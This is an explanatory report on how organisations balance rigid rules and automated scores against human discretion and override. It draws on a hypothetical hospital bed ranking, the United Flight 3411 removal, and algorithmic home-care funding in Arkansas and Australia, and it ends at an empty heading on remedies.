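# Rigid automated procedures and human discretion in high-stakes decisions

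## Rules, scores and human discretion: the terms and the reasons for rules

Organisations that make the same kind of decision many times usually set a procedure for it rather than leave each case to the judgement of whoever is on duty. Airlines use procedures to choose which passenger gives up a seat on a full flight, employers use them to sort applications, and public agencies use them to work out how many hours of help a frail person gets at home. Staff may apply the procedure by hand, or software may run it, with or without artificial intelligence (AI). TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, counts both systems that run on predefined rules and systems that learn from data as automated decision-making. Either kind can get a case wrong, and then it matters a great deal whether anyone has the authority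 to decide that case differently.

### One bed, two patients

Suppose a hospital has two patients who could use the one free bed in its high-dependency unit, where nurses watch patients far more closely than on an ordinary ward. Software calculates a number from 0 to 100 for each patient, using the age, pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level in their record. Mr Hale gets 64 and Mrs Ortega gets 58. Hospital policy gives the bed to the patient with the higher number, so it goes to Mr Hale.

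A score is a figure computed from data about a case, which an organisation uses to rank or sort cases. A rule is an instruction that fixes the outcome when specified facts are present, whether a person or software applies it. People often confuse the two, but a score doesn't determine the outcome until someone attaches a rule to it, such as "highest first" or "nobody below 40".

The night nurse knows things that the score leaves out. Mr Hale runs marathons, and the slow pulse that raised his score is normal for him. Mrs Ortega breathes through a tube in her neck, and the one nurse on her ward who can clear it safely has just gone home sick. If the night nurse had discretion, meaning the authority to choose the outcome by weighing the particular facts of the case, she could send Mrs Ortega to the unit. Frontline staff, the people who deal with a case directly, often lack that authority. The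 nurse may instead be able to use escalation, which means passing the case to someone with wider authority, here the duty doctor, before the decision takes effect. The doctor is then the reviewer, who checks the system's outcome and can confirm or replace it. Replacing it is called an override. TechDispatch treats this power as part of overseeing a system, and defines the human operator as someone with the training to supervise the system and enough authority to override it. A doctor who can read the ranking but not change it does not meet that definition.

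The hospital may also have written an exception clause, which allows departures from the rule on stated grounds. It might let the duty doctor change the order "where a ward cannot safely give the care a patient needs tonight". An appeal is a request to reconsider a decision after it has been made. It comes from the affected person, the one whose seat, job, benefit or safety the decision concerns, who here is Mrs Ortega. An appeal can restore a benefit payment with arrears, but it does little for a patient who needed the bed last night.

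### Advisory, default and binding

How much the ranking counts is still open. The hospital could use it in three ways, which differ most clearly in what happens if nobody acts.

| Form | If nobody acts | What the duty doctor may do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The bed stays empty | Choose either patient, with the score as one fact among others |
| Default | Mr Hale moves at 22:00 | Send Mrs Ortega instead, and give a reason |
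| Binding | Mr Hale moves at 22:00 | Report a problem, while the order stands |

In legal philosophy, *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that serves a purpose. A decision-maker can treat the generalisation as a rule of thumb and drop it whenever it fails to serve that purpose, which is roughly how a doctor uses an advisory ranking. Or she can treat it as entrenched, which means it gives her a reason to follow it even when the result is wrong. Rules with presumptive force fall between the two, and she follows them unless she has "a reason of great strength" not to. She does not examine every case fully for such a reason. Schauer tentatively suggests that she takes a quick look and follows the rule unless she sees an obvious reason not to.

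A default works in much the same way. The doctor treats Mr Hale's place as settled until the nurse rings about the breathing tube, rather than deciding afresh who needs the bed most. Schauer regards his categories as points on a continuum, and many procedures fall between the rows of the table. For example, a hospital might allow changes to the order only with two signatures.

The choice among the three forms is separate from how the hospital got its score. A committee of doctors could have written a points table by hand, assigning points for a low oxygen level and for age. Or engineers could have used machine learning, in which the system detects patterns in a large number of examples, so experts do not have to supply the knowledge (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*). In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*,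 a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish learned models that imitate past human judgement, such as the choices the hospital's consultants made over ten years, from those that predict an outcome, such as which patients will get worse within a day.

The hospital can offer any of these scores to the doctor as advice, make it the default, or require the doctor to follow it. A procedure's rigidity comes from the authority the organisation gives the result, so a one-line rule on a laminated card can be as rigid as any software, and a very elaborate model can serve only as advice.

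Practice can differ from the written policy in either direction. Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguishes decisions that software makes alone from those that people make with its help, but warns that many of the risks of discrimination are similar in both, because people may follow the computer blindly. The tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what it failed to flag, is usually called automation bias. If nobody ever changes a default, it works as a binding rule. Staff can also use discretion that the policy doesn't give them. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, cites the legal scholar Keith Hawkins, who notes that an organisation may formally grant discretion or staff may simply assume it. For example, a nurse who cannot change the ranking can still measure Mrs Ortega's oxygen again at a bad moment and enter the lower figure.

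### Why organisations want rules

Equal treatment is the most obvious reason for rules. Without a rule, Mrs Ortega's chances depend on who is working. One doctor favours the younger patient and another the sicker one, and either may choose differently at the end of a long night. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan base the case for consistency on the belief that similar people should get similar decisions unless there is a reason to treat them differently, and they add that people cannot plan their lives around decisions they cannot predict. Automation helps because someone has to set the scheme in advance, and the software then applies it the same way every time. But a consistent scheme is not necessarily a sensible one, since a hospital could consistently fill its beds in alphabetical order.

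Rules also save time. The software ranks two patients in a moment, while the duty doctor may not have time for a meeting about them. Managers can forecast what a service will cost, because a rule limits how generous any one employee can be. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, find that automated systems have made large tax and benefit agencies much faster and in many respects fairer, since the prejudices of individual officials no longer affect who gets what.

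Favouritism is a danger wherever staff choose freely. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public, Lipsky (1980) counts favouritism and stereotyping among the worst ways in which overloaded staff cope with their work. He attributes them to the structure of the work, with its huge caseloads and thin resources, rather than to bad character. This makes the problem harder to fix by hiring better people, which strengthens the case for a rule. A learned model protects against favouritism less well than a hand-written rule if it is trained on the old decisions, because it may reproduce the favouritism in them.

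Rules also give an institution a defence when someone complains. The hospital can show Mrs Ortega's family the policy and the two numbers. In public administration this defence has constitutional weight. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the continental European ideal of legality, under which officials may act only on general rules that the legislature has already made public, so that citizens are protected from random treatment. Individual employees can use the same defence less admirably. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A doctor who follows the ranking and gives Mr Hale the bed can point to the policy if Mrs Ortega dies, but a doctor who overrides it will have to explain that decision if Mr Hale dies. A procedure meant to help doctors use their judgement could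 therefore end up beyond question on the ward, without anyone having decided that it should.

Schauer adds two arguments that do not depend on predictability or cost. The first is about who should decide. If a committee has debated for months whether age should affect who gets a hospital bed, a doctor who sets its answer aside is changing the policy, and she may not have the authority to do that even if the change is a good one. The second is that people who are allowed to depart from rules make mistakes, just as rules produce some wrong results, so a fair comparison has to count both kinds of error.

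Human discretion can add more mistakes than it corrects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital fills 1,000 beds in a year and the ranking picks the wrong patient 60 times. Doctors override it 80 times, an override rate (the share of system outcomes that people replace) of 8 per cent. In 30 of those cases they correct a mistake. The other 50 are wrong overrides, which replace a correct outcome with a worse one. The hospital now has 80 wrong decisions instead of the 60 it would have had with the rule alone. When a rule is right most of the time, staff have far more correct outcomes to spoil than mistakes to catch, so even a modest rate of wrong overrides can cancel out the gain. This count treats every mistake as equally bad, but if the 30 corrections saved lives and the 50 wrong overrides caused a few hours' delay, the doctors did well. Whether discretion helps therefore has to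 be measured in each setting.

### What rules miss

A rigid rule is useful because it picks out a few facts and ignores the rest. The case against such rules begins with the same feature, because it means a rule will cover some cases it should not and miss others it should cover. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, which everyone knows is an imperfect guide to who drives responsibly. In the hospital, the ranking covers too much when it counts Mr Hale's athletic pulse as a warning sign, and too little when it leaves out Mrs Ortega's breathing tube.

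The hospital can fix some of this by adding a field for breathing tubes. But the tube was dangerous only because a particular nurse went home, and next month the problem will come from something else, perhaps a broken lift or a patient who cannot call for help in a language the ward understands. Schauer argues more generally that even a rule that seems to fit perfectly may meet a circumstance nobody could have imagined when drafting it. Other facts are easy to foresee but hard to record. An experienced nurse, for example, may see that a patient looks worse than an hour ago well before any number in the record changes.

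Software makes the problem worse. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that an organisation that automates a decision has to settle in advance every criterion that will count. People can then offer only evidence that matches an existing field, so they may be unable to submit a fact that would immediately change a human decision-maker's mind. They may also be unable to correct errors. A patient can tell a doctor that the record has the wrong date of birth, but may have no way to correct the date used in an automated ranking.

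Machine learning does not remove the limit. A model can use many more facts than a points table, but only recorded ones, and it still scores Mrs Ortega by what happened to earlier patients who resembled her in those respects. If the data do not include staff sickness, the model cannot take it into account, however much it is trained.

### Where the discretion goes

Lipsky's larger claim was that frontline staff make policy as well as carry it out. They have wide discretion over the people in front of them, and their separate choices add up to what the agency does. If the night doctors in the invented hospital usually find a bed for a young parent, the hospital has a policy of favouring young parents, whatever its written rules are.

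He also thought that managers could not eliminate this discretion. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programme, and some call for a response to the person involved. People want public services to be impartial, but also to show compassion in special circumstances. Adding rules may not help, because they can become so numerous and contradictory that staff have to choose which ones to enforce. He observed that reformers limit discretion at some times and expand it at others. He wrote in 1980 that society was not ready to hand decisions about people to "machines and programmed formats".

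Two decades later Bovens and Zouridis argued that some large agencies had done very nearly that. They identified three stages in the history of two Dutch agencies, which the hospital example can illustrate but not prove. At the street level, the doctor decides and the computer stores the notes. At the screen level, the software proposes Mr Hale for the bed and the doctor accepts or rejects the proposal. At the system level, the software assigns the bed and sends the porter, and staff look at the case only if somebody objects. Bovens and Zouridis confined their claim to what they call "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and left open whether nursing, teaching or policing would change in the same way.

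At the last stage, the people who turn the policy into software still exercise discretion, because policies contain vague words. If the hospital's policy says that beds go to patients "in urgent need", a designer has to decide what number counts as urgent, how old a blood pressure reading may be, and what happens when one is missing. With a learned model, the largest choice is what to predict. A model that predicts death will rank some patients at the top whom no bed can save, while one that predicts how much a patient would gain from the bed may rank them near the bottom. Choosing what to predict is therefore a decision about who should live, though it can look like a technical setting. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that system designers, together with the legal and IT specialists around them, have taken over the policy-making role that Lipsky found in frontline staff.

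In their later study, Zouridis and colleagues call the designers the new street-level bureaucrats, "although they never see an individual case". They add data analysts, who search the records for patterns and suggest which cases deserve attention. But they say ministers and senior managers still have the formal power to approve what designers propose, and in complicated areas of law frontline staff keep some control through the information they enter. Even where people still decide, software increasingly selects which cases reach them. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from the wider research that algorithms in public services often redistribute discretion rather than eliminate it.

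So automation often moves discretion to people who never meet the affected person, and this changes the kind of mistake an organisation makes. A doctor who misjudges Mrs Ortega does so once, with her in the room and a nurse at hand to object. A designer who gives too much weight to a slow pulse misjudges every athlete who comes through the hospital until somebody notices. One correction by the designer then fixes all the later cases, but it depends on facts like the marathon running or the missing nurse, which people on the ward are better placed to learn than the designer.

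## Finding where a decision was really made: United Express Flight 3411

On 9 April 2017, airport security officers at Chicago O'Hare dragged a 69-year-old doctor, David Dao, off a United Express flight to Louisville because the airline wanted his seat for a crew member. His lawyers said he had a concussion, a broken nose and two missing teeth (Aratani, *United*, Washington Post, April 2017). At a hearing three weeks later, a congresswoman asked United's chief executive, Oscar Munoz, how the airline had decided who must leave the plane, and he called it a "simple, automatic process" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Oversight of U.S. Airline Customer Service*, 2017). The sorting of passengers was automatic, but people made the other decisions that evening.

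### The evening in order

Most of this sequence comes from United's own account, which Klint (2017) reproduced in *United Shares Comprehensive Timeline of UA3411*. Republic Airline was flying the 70-seat aircraft under United's brand, and it was scheduled to depart at 5:40 pm. Before boarding, United had one more passenger than seats. Nobody volunteered to take a later flight, so staff turned away a passenger who had no seat assignment, and everyone else boarded.

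An earlier flight to Louisville, due to leave at 2:55 pm, was still on the ground with a mechanical fault. Four Republic crew members had places on it, and they had to reach Louisville in time to rest before flying to Newark early on Monday. Without them, United expected to cancel at least one flight and disrupt more than 100 passengers. So someone moved the four to Flight 3411, which was full. United wrote only that the crew "were booked on flight 3411", without giving the name or job title of the person who booked them. A forum thread, *Fly the not-so-friendly skies*, quotes United's review as conceding that its policies did not prohibit such a late booking.

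By now the passengers were in their seats. An agent offered an $800 travel credit, with meals and a hotel, and nobody took it. (United's letter to the Senate put the offer at $1,000, Klint notes.) The agent then ran the procedure for bumping passengers against their will, which selected four people. A United supervisor went aboard and spoke to one couple, who left. The other two were Dao and his wife, and Dao refused. The supervisor consulted a zone controller, who oversees a group of gates and who indicated that United would call the authorities. The supervisor went back, asked Dao again and warned him.

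At this point one passenger offered to leave for $1,000, but United needed two. Others would go only if the airline promised to get them to Louisville that night, and United refused because the delayed flight might never leave. That flight did leave, several hours late, with one of the bumped passengers on board.

Officers from the Chicago Department of Aviation arrived and could not talk Dao into leaving. The supervisor stepped off the plane to try to reach a manager, but the officers pulled Dao from his seat without waiting for an answer.

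### What the selection rule used

Fox Business' *How United selects passengers for involuntary bumping* gives the order that United published after the incident:

1. Anyone without a seat assignment goes first.
2. Next come the passengers who paid the lowest fares.
3. Check-in time separates passengers who paid the same fare.
4. Members of the frequent-flyer programme with status keep their seats unless everyone left has status, in which case the lowest status goes first.
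5. Unaccompanied minors and passengers with disabilities are exempt.

The public description of the procedure may be incomplete. In *Read United Airlines CEO's Full Response to Lawmakers*, Toh (2017) reports that Munoz named fare class and domestic itineraries as the deciding factors on Flight 3411. Fox Business' list does not include itineraries, so anyone auditing the procedure would need to see the software's settings as well as the public description.

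Everything on the list comes from airline records. Fellow passengers said that Dao had patients to see the next morning, but the rule made no allowance for that, for whether a traveller could manage with a flight the next day, or for the fact that Dao was already seated. According to View from the Wing's *United Unveiled Its Response to the Passenger Dragging Incident*, the public saw a big moral difference between stopping someone at the gate and throwing them out of a seat.

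Choosing passengers in a different order would not have solved this. Alaska Airlines told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it first picks passengers without a seat assignment, then whoever checked in last. Southwest also picks the last to check in. Some people will find these rules fairer because they ignore fares, but they don't take a doctor's patients into account either.

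A call for volunteers lets passengers act on their own circumstances without having to explain or prove them. A passenger with patients to see can keep quiet, while someone with a free Monday takes the money. According to United figures reported by The Points Guy, 95.6 per cent of the customers the airline denied boarding in 2016 were volunteers. The selection rule was applied to the other 3,765, out of 86.8 million passengers, a count that excludes United Express flights like this one. Whether the rule is tolerable as a last resort therefore depends on how hard staff first try to find volunteers, and on Flight 3411 they had to stop early.

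### What staff at the gate could do

The gate agents could announce the offer, run the procedure, ask the people it named to leave, and fetch a supervisor. They could not:

- change the four names, because United had automated the selection
- raise the offer beyond their limit
- arrange other transport, such as a car or a flight to a nearby airport.

United's president, Kirby (2017), conceded in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation* that staff lacked the authority to offer enough money or other ways to travel. The captain's emergency authority did not help either, because, as United admitted, there was no safety or security issue.

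The limit on offers made sense if you compared only what United would pay a volunteer with what it would owe a passenger it bumped involuntarily, but that comparison left out what happens when a passenger refuses to move. According to View from the Wing, federal rules capped the payment for involuntary bumping at $1,350, and probably at less, because the formula was four times the one-way fare. Paying a volunteer more than that would have looked wasteful.

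Time pressure may also have led agents to bump passengers. One Mile at a Time's *The Root Cause Of United's Denied Boarding Fiasco* argues that United's reservation software made rebooking volunteers so slow that hurried agents bumped someone instead. This travel blog's diagnosis concerns the airline in general and isn't evidence about this gate, but it is a plausible explanation of how a last resort could become a habit.

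After the selection, staff had a set procedure to follow. In his first letter to employees, part of which Live and Let's Fly reproduced, Munoz wrote that staff had followed established procedures, and the attached summary said they had "no choice but to call" the officers. Three weeks later he told the House committee that the protocol was to ask law enforcement for help once incentives failed, and that this was wrong.

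United's review noted that officers had been effective in the past at getting passengers to comply. Calling them therefore looked like making a slightly firmer request, and staff had little reason to plan for a passenger who refused the officers too.

### Which step caused the harm

The selection rule, the lack of alternatives and the use of force may each be partly to blame. One way to separate their effects is to imagine changing one at a time and ask how the evening would have gone.

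The selection rule determined who was at risk. If United had used Southwest's rule, the software might have picked four other people, and Dao might have flown home. But four passengers would still have had to leave, and any who refused would have met the same officers.

One passenger had already agreed to leave for $1,000, and others were willing if they could arrive that night. If the supervisor could have offered $2,000, or a car for the drive of roughly 300 miles, a second volunteer would very probably have come forward, and both Daos could have stayed on the plane.

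If the officers had walked away, Dao would have been unhurt, and United would have had to improve its offer or leave some of its crew behind. ALPA (2017), the union for United's pilots, blamed the incident on gross excessive force by Chicago personnel. The union was speaking for employees who faced public anger over the video, but the city largely agreed. Its aviation commissioner, Ginger Evans, testified that the officers broke procedures allowing force only when absolutely necessary for safety and security (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *Questions, Answers, and Perspectives on the Current State of Airline Travel*, 2018). On the officers' side, Aratani quotes a report that Dao fought them and that they used "minimal but necessary force".

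The force caused the injuries, and the officers had the last chance to prevent them. Security officers were handling a seating dispute because of the lack of alternatives, which was the problem United could most easily have fixed in advance. The selection rule contributed less than either the force or the lack of alternatives.

The federal regulator's findings fit this reading. In a letter to United on 12 May, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2017) concluded that the airline had "properly established" non-discriminatory selection criteria and had used them. It found no evidence of discrimination by race, national origin, sex or the other grounds covered by the rules it enforces. It did find that United had committed two violations, by initially paying one of the five bumped passengers the wrong compensation and by not giving the Daos written notice of their rights at the airport. The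 Department took no enforcement action because it saw no pattern of violations or egregious conduct. It did not review the officers' actions because it does not investigate police conduct.

Airlines may bump people involuntarily only when too few volunteers come forward. Once one passenger had volunteered, United needed only one of the Daos' two seats, so one of them could have stayed on board. Witnesses disagreed about whether anyone had offered them this, and the Department called the conflict unresolvable. A short note made at the time of each offer might have settled it.

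An audit of only the selection criteria would have passed Flight 3411. A lawful and neutral rule can still lead to a disaster if the steps around it leave no alternative. It is less clear whether the removal itself was lawful. Some lawyers argued that the rules on denied boarding did not cover a passenger already in his seat, and United settled with Dao before any court could decide.

### What changed afterwards

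Munoz (2017), in *Testimony before the House Transportation & Infrastructure Committee*, listed ten changes. They sort as follows, with dates in 2017.

| What it altered | Changes |
|---|---|
| When the rule applies | Seated passengers keep their seats unless safety or security is at risk (27 April). Crew must book at least 60 minutes before departure unless seats are open (14 April). United overbooks less on flights that attract few volunteers. An automated system seeks volunteers at check-in (later in the year). |
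| Staff's powers | Volunteers can receive up to $10,000 (28 April). A new team finds other airlines, airports or ground transport (June). Frontline staff get yearly training (August). An app lets them compensate passengers on the spot (later in the year). |
| Later steps | United calls law enforcement only for safety and security issues (12 April). |
| Nothing relevant to this flight | United pays $1,500 for a permanently lost bag (June). |

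None of United's ten policy changes altered the order in which it selected passengers to lose their seats. Munoz told the House committee that United still chose them by fare and frequent-flyer status. Keeping that order is defensible if it was not the main problem.

He gave two different accounts of what went wrong. In his opening statement, he said that perhaps the largest failure was that employees lacked the authority to do what was right. Under questioning, he stressed prevention, saying that once staff are in such a situation, "no rules, no empowerment, no training can deal with that". The second claim goes too far, because the supervisor came close to finding enough volunteers. But it is a fair warning against giving staff wider powers and then expecting them to fix every bad decision made earlier. A later section covers how to design those powers.

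View from the Wing doubted the change on law enforcement because airline staff still judge what counts as a safety or security issue and can describe an argument as one. Chicago closed part of that gap. Evans testified that from 10 April the airport's security officers would board aircraft only for an immediate medical issue or an imminent physical threat. United also took time to introduce gate agents' new powers. Klint (2017) reported in *How United Airlines Will Empower Gate Agents with More Discretion* that in September Munoz was still touring the airline's hubs to talk to agents about them.

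Congress then made the protection for boarded passengers law in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018. An airline may not involuntarily remove a passenger who has a confirmed reservation, checked in on time and had their boarding pass accepted by the gate agent. The Department of Transportation added this to its rules in 2021, with exceptions for safety, security, health and disruptive or unlawful behaviour. Airlines can still bump passengers before boarding and decide the order in which they are selected.

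### Tracing a decision step by step

The same approach works for other procedures. An investigator lists every step in order, starting well before the affected person hears anything, and makes a person or job title the subject of each sentence. A step that can only be described in the passive voice, like the crew booking, needs more investigation. The investigator then asks who could have stopped the process at each step, what authority they had to do so, and what they would have risked. For Flight 3411, the answers look roughly like this, though the risks are partly inferred.

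| Step | Who could have stopped | With what authority | At what cost to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving four crew members to a full flight | Whoever booked them | Probably enough, as policy allowed the booking but did not clearly require it | Blame for a cancelled flight on Monday |
| Ending the call for volunteers | The gate agent | None to offer more than the limit | A late departure |
| Selecting four passengers | Nobody at the gate | None, as the order was already in the software | Does not arise |
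| Telling Dao to leave | The supervisor | Could keep seeking volunteers, but apparently not pay them more | A late departure, or crew left behind |
| Calling the officers | The supervisor or zone controller | Unclear, as the protocol called for it | Having to justify a departure from protocol |
| Pulling Dao from his seat | The officers | Full, as their own policy restricted force | Walking away from a man who had defied them |

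If the answer is "nobody," the procedure needs an override there, or an earlier point at which someone can step in. "Unclear" is nearly as bad, because employees who are unsure of their authority will usually follow the procedure. Comparing the people who have authority with the people who face the consequences is also useful. Whoever booked the crew could have prevented the dispute but did not have to board the plane and ask anyone to leave. The supervisor who had to do that could by then offer the passengers very little.

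## When staff are forbidden to override: home-care formulas in Arkansas and Australia

United's gate staff could not change the four names, but they could still look for volunteers. Two governments gave even less discretion to the staff who assess frail and disabled people at home. Under systems introduced in Arkansas in 2016 and in Australia in November 2025, a trained assessor asked the questions, a formula set the amount of care, and the assessor could not change it.

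### Arkansas

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pay attendants who help disabled and older people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and set their weekly hours of care by her own judgement. The state then kept the visits but replaced the nurse's judgement with a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to her questions and assigned each group a number of hours. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose hours fell from 56 a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. Some recipients gained hours, but nurses could not override the formula for those who lost them.

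Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of several recipients, and the litigation revealed coding errors. The software mishandled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of care hours, mostly too few. It also failed to account correctly for diabetes. A nurse who noticed either error could not have corrected it for an individual recipient.

The state courts ruled on the narrower ground that the Department of Human Services had not given the public proper notice before changing its method, and in May 2018 a judge ordered it to stop using the formula. The courts did not decide whether a formula may bind nurses, so a government that followed the right steps could still try it. Australia wrote its formula's authority into law.

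### How answers become a funding level

Support at Home is the Australian government's programme of paid help for older people who want to stay in their own homes. It has eight ongoing funding levels, which ranged from about A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year when the programme launched on 1 November 2025. A person's level comes from the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire that uses algorithms.

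The assessors work for outside organisations. In December 2024 the health department awarded these organisations five-year contracts worth $1.5 billion, according to the federal auditor's page *Aged care single assessment system* (ANAO). Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that an assessor asks about the person's physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. A complex case can take three hours, and assessors do about 24 per cent of assessments by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a report on a 2026 Senate hearing.

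The software then works through three layers, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) described in papers it released under freedom-of-information law:

1. Functional ability, meaning what the person can and cannot do.
2. Unmet need, meaning how far existing help falls short. A woman who cannot shower alone but lives with a husband who helps her is better placed than one who lives by herself.
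3. Compounding factors, which make a case more complex than others with the same abilities and the same help. The algorithm handles these with regression equations, formulas that give each factor a numerical weight.

The result may be one of the eight levels, a place in the Commonwealth Home Support Programme for people with lower needs, or a finding that the person is ineligible for ongoing help. A separate algorithm sets the priority category, which reflects how urgently the person needs support.

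Assessors can also write notes in free-text boxes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Officials told the hearing that the notes help the assessor write a support plan once the funding level is known. Senator David Pocock asked how important the notes could be if they didn't affect the level of care or its priority.

An assessment delegate then makes the formal decision. Julia Atkinson, a department official, told the hearing that delegates provide a "check and balance" by making sure assessors have filled in the tool as they were trained to. In her account, the assessor's own decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. The delegate can question the inputs but has to accept the level they produce, and so lacks the authority to count as a human operator under TechDispatch's definition.

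When the programme began, people who thought their level was wrong could not calculate it from the published rules. In an email of 19 October 2025, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released, an official wrote that the Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. The official added that the funding algorithm for residential care followed the same approach, and that independent experts could examine the IAT algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Experts given access by the department may be able to do so, but an older person assigned level 4 had no way to check why it wasn't level 5. In its talking points for assessment organisations, the department stated that the Rules defined the criteria for each level, but did not mention the missing equations.

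### The government's case

The government had reason to be unhappy with the old arrangements, which gave assessors wide discretion. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the hearing that people with similar clinical needs had received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved roughly 20 to 25 per cent of home-care packages at level four, the highest in the old programme, but the share reached 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also cited $4 billion of unspent package money as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

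The regional gap is the better evidence. Some places have older or sicker populations, but the difference in health would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. The unspent money is harder to interpret, because people also leave money unspent when they can't find a care worker.

Since funds are limited, a generous decision for one person can mean less money or a longer wait for someone else, who is not present when the assessor decides. The department therefore has a reasonable argument for making the level binding, because letting every assessor override it could bring back the differences the formula was meant to remove. In its prepared answers for assessment organisations, the department ruled out overriding the algorithm even for First Nations people, though assessors could choose culturally appropriate tests within the questionnaire.

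In its talking points, the department also cites more than 22,000 assessments behind the algorithm and 11 clinically validated tests that assessors can use within the IAT. But each test is validated for its own purpose, and good tests of memory and mobility do not guarantee that a formula combining them will assign the right amount of money.

The trial data had gaps. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data for the department, counted 22,002 assessments from a three-month pilot that began in April 2023. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants completed the incontinence scales or the depression scale, probably because few met the criteria for taking them. Very few took the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors of their importance. Taylor Fry examined whether the data were fit for building a classification system but did not review the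 modelling, and it urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that a Senate hearing revealed nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout. This doesn't contradict the department's figure, because the 2023 trial tested the questions and collected data for a model, and the final algorithm came later.

### What happens when people ask for reconsideration

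Finally, the government points to the right to appeal. An older person or their registered supporter has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to reconsider it.

Many people have used this right. Liao counts 989 requests from November 2025 to early June 2026, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old assessment system. The department had finalised 606 of them:

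| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision confirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 22 per cent of the requests it finalised, or 59 per cent of those in which it either confirmed or changed the decision. Earlier in the year, officials had told the Senate hearing that 24 of the first 181 finalised reviews, about 13 per cent, had led to a different decision. None of these percentages is the algorithm's error rate, because people who appeal are not a random sample. A later section explains how to read such figures.

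Some of the original decisions were changed on review, and reviews could be slow. In early June, 383 people were still waiting. For someone who needs help getting out of bed, months on too low a level of support can do harm that a later correction won't undo.

A reconsideration may also be limited in what it can change. The law requires classification decisions to follow the criteria in the Rules, and a reviewer presumably has to follow them too. A reviewer can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire and get a new level. But if every answer is right and the level still makes no clinical sense, the reviewer may be unable to change it.

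### The Ombudsman and the Senate committee

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) and called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review. The Ombudsman reported on 26 October and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Assessors had no legal authority to replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate, and public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results.

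The Ombudsman also found that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the Royal Commission into Robodebt, an earlier scheme in which the government used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. One was that people should be able to seek review, get an explanation in plain language and see the rules and algorithms behind a decision. The other was that the government should have a body check and audit its automated decisions.

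The Ombudsman wrote that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box". The official who denied this a year earlier meant that experts could in principle take the model apart, but the Ombudsman was concerned with what people outside the department could see. The department published more about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the launch. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the material to reproduce a result.

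In response, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 others from 2024–25, which it had used to change the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. But as EconoTimes notes, the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or work out how often they were wrong. The report is therefore strong evidence about the lack of authority and explanation, but it does not establish whether the formula is less accurate than the assessors it replaced.

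Evidence from the sector does not settle that either. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has more than 150 examples of older people with incorrect outcomes. Those cases deserve attention, but providers have a financial interest in higher levels, and the examples don't show how often errors occur. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among the settings that too often accelerate people's decline, along with long waits, co-payments, higher service prices and over-reliance on hardship processes, so the tool's own share of the harm is hard to isolate.

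The Senate inquiry covered the whole programme, with terms of reference ranging from financial hardship to the effect on hospitals, according to the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* page. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported that in late November 2026 the committee recommended that clinicians should be able to override the assessment algorithms. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that this was an interim report, which called for immediate changes to the law and linked flawed scoring to severe delays and premature admissions to hospital or residential care. The findings strengthen the case for an override, though submissions and hearings are better at establishing that harm occurs than at measuring how often.

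### The remedies on offer

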